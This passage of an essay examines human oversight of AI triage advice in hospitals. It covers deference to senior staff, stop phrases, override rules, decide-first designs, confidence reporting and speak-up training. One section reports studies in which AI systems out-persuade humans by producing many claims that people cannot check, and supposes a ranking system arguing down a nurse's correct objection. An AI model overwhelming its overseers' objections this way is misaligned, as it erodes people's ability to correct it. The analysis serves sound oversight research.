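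If each person checks less, many more errors could get through. Suppose three colleagues each independently check half of the rankings and catch every error in the ones they check. A wrong ranking gets past all three 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If the senior doctor's assurance makes each of them check only a fifth of the rankings, it gets past them 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

The error may also leave his reputation unharmed. People turned against a confident witness once they learned the witness had made a mistake, but the team may never connect a patient's decline in the waiting room with the ranking, because the patient might have got worse anyway. Horizon's defenders kept their credibility for years partly because each subpostmaster saw only their own branch.

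The senior doctor's competence and authority make his endorsement dangerous because others may not check it, even though Article 26 requires these qualities and they make him look like a better overseer than the nurse. If a hospital responds to ignored objections by appointing more senior overseers, it may therefore get more unchecked endorsements.

### Stop phrases and rules about who prevails

A hospital could give overseers a fixed phrase, such as "Stop the system", that requires everyone to pause first and discuss it afterwards. Aviation relies on standard phrases like this. The experiments above don't show whether the idea would work with AI advice, because none of those on switching off a robot randomly assigned people to hear an order or a suggestion. The best evidence that explicit wording matters comes from comparing different versions of Milgram's experiment.

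The drawback is false alarms. If the nurse uses the phrase whenever she thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous error, and her estimates are accurate, nine out of ten stops will be unnecessary. Colleagues may start to resent them. If the hospital discourages false alarms, she may use the phrase only when she is sure and keep quiet about other possible errors.

A fixed rule about whose instruction prevails would make persuasion unnecessary. Since 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization has required pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) when it contradicts a controller. Because the rule changed for everyone, there is no comparison group. The experience also transfers poorly to advice about patients, because a ranking system has no coordinating role like the one TCAS has between two aircraft.

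The danger is a rule that favours the wrong source. Suppose the nurse is right about 80% of patients and the system about 90%, their errors are independent, and half of the patients are urgent. Out of 100 patients, they will disagree about 26. The system will be right about 18 of these and the nurse about 8. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as seeing somebody too early, three possible rules have these results:

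| Whose ranking prevails | Emergencies missed | Patients seen too early | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's | 9 | 9 | 99 |
| The system's | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Whichever is more urgent | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Always following the nurse is the worst rule here, although it may look the most like human oversight. Always following the system is better, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override the output. The rule that favours urgency does best because it accounts for the harm of each mistake. It also gives a hesitant nurse as much power as a confident one. But it lengthens the queue for everyone else, and if missed emergencies and early appointments were equally bad, it would do worse than always following the system.

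### Deciding before hearing anyone else

Making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's is one safeguard that researchers have tested directly with AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. Three designs that forced people to think, including one that required them to decide for themselves first, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

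Safeguards against a machine's influence can have a more serious drawback than unpopularity. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that such a safeguard can also weaken the influence of other people, including an overseer with a correct objection.

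Both studies concern what people do before they see a machine's answer. A natural extension is to have the team write down its view before the senior doctor speaks, which would at least record any disagreement with him. The experiments by Kahn and colleagues and by Hou and Jung can't show whether this would help, because every participant answered first. It would also be useless in a cockpit when the crew has only seconds to act.

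### Confidence as a number

Overseers could replace "I'm sure" and "maybe" with a probability, and the hospital could display how often they had been right at each level. The closest test with AI advice used the machine's confidence rather than a person's. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing a system's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but was not enough to improve their decisions. The paper suggests that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, which an overseer who has examined the patient may have.

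Giving a probability without a record of the overseer's past accuracy could make matters worse, because students tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. But a record takes time to build. If an overseer says "90%" but is right only 70% of the time, the hospital would need about 24 such statements with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. That is feasible for daily rankings but not for emergency stops that happen twice a year, and new staff would have no record at all.

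### Training people to challenge

For decades, aviation and medicine have trained junior staff to challenge their seniors. Two studies tested such training with anaesthetists, though neither involved AI. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) found that trainees challenged senior doctors more after practising in a simulator. It compared the same trainees before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the simulator. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to training or a control group and found that the training made no detectable difference.

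The closest evidence involving automated advice comes from Skitka's second experiment, where explaining automation bias to students cut the number of wrong directives they followed by about a third. But the explanation taught them to doubt a machine, which is a different skill from telling a consultant in front of the ward that he is wrong about a machine.

Training can also make people challenge AI outputs too often. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of overcorrection, in which overseers discount good outputs along with bad ones, and they suggest that Article 14 may encourage providers to err in this direction. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and patients who lose the benefit of correct advice.

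### Arguing with a fluent system

The doctor might also respond to the nurse's objection by asking the system to defend its ranking. A system built on a language model can produce a page of reasons almost instantly, and the nurse would then have to argue against them.

Experiments on persuasion suggest that this would be difficult. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, reported four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated how far they agreed with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers compared each change with the effect of a chat about something non-political:

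| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching lasted about eight hours, and the debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval: −0.5 to 2.5).

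The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were false.

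Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer hedges than the humans, but also fewer boosters, which are words that strengthen a claim, and its advantage was no smaller after Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for both. This suggests that teaching the nurse to sound surer would not be enough against a system that can make far more claims. Limiting the length of the system's defence might help her more, though nobody tested this on a ward.

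The AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Most of its effect on opinions faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would offer little protection in a hospital, where the decision takes minutes.

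The experiments do not show that an overseer would lose an argument against an AI. Each conversation had only one persuader, either a human or an AI. The AI was instructed to persuade, which a ranking system normally wouldn't be. Participants were chatting by text with strangers and had not been told whether their partner was human, whereas the doctor knows which reasons come from the software and may have worked with the nurse for years. The conversations were also about policy opinions, which can't be checked the way a doctor can check a patient's condition. The nurse could do better by asking the doctor to come and look at the patient than by arguing.

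### The case for letting overseers hedge

Much of the advice above treats hesitation as a defect. The opposing view is that an overseer's hedges contain useful information, which training in assertiveness could remove.

Suppose the nurse raises 100 objections. She sounds firm about 50 of them and is right about 45. She hedges about the other 50 and is right about 20. Her colleagues act at once when she is firm and check when she hedges, and a check always finds the right answer, so they make 5 mistakes and carry out 50 checks. After assertiveness training, she sounds firm every time. If her colleagues keep acting at once on firm objections, they will make 35 mistakes. If they check everything, they will carry out twice as many checks and delay their response to the 45 correct objections that used to get immediate action.

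This is a strong argument if colleagues check hedged objections. If they ignore such objections, they miss the 20 errors that were correctly flagged. Training would then prevent those 20 misses but cause 30 unnecessary interventions, which is worthwhile when a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The argument also assumes that the nurse hedges when she is in doubt. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports the value of hedges in a language model's answers, since people got more questions right when the system expressed uncertainty. The evidence on human speakers is less encouraging. Powerless speech was associated with poverty and lack of education in the courtroom recordings, and softened speech was associated with junior rank in cockpits. If the nurse is right equally often when she hedges and when she doesn't, her colleagues can learn nothing about the patient from her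 hedges, and training would not remove any useful information. A hospital could check this before paying for training by recording how overseers word their objections and how often each kind proves correct.

Overseers could also give a firm order while admitting their doubt, as in "Stop the system. I think there's a one in three chance it's wrong." If people comply because someone with the authority to do so has given a clear order, this should work as well as "Stop the system" alone. If they comply only when they believe the overseer is right, many will keep using the system after hearing "one in three", unless the hospital has taught them that a one in three chance of error is reason enough to stop.
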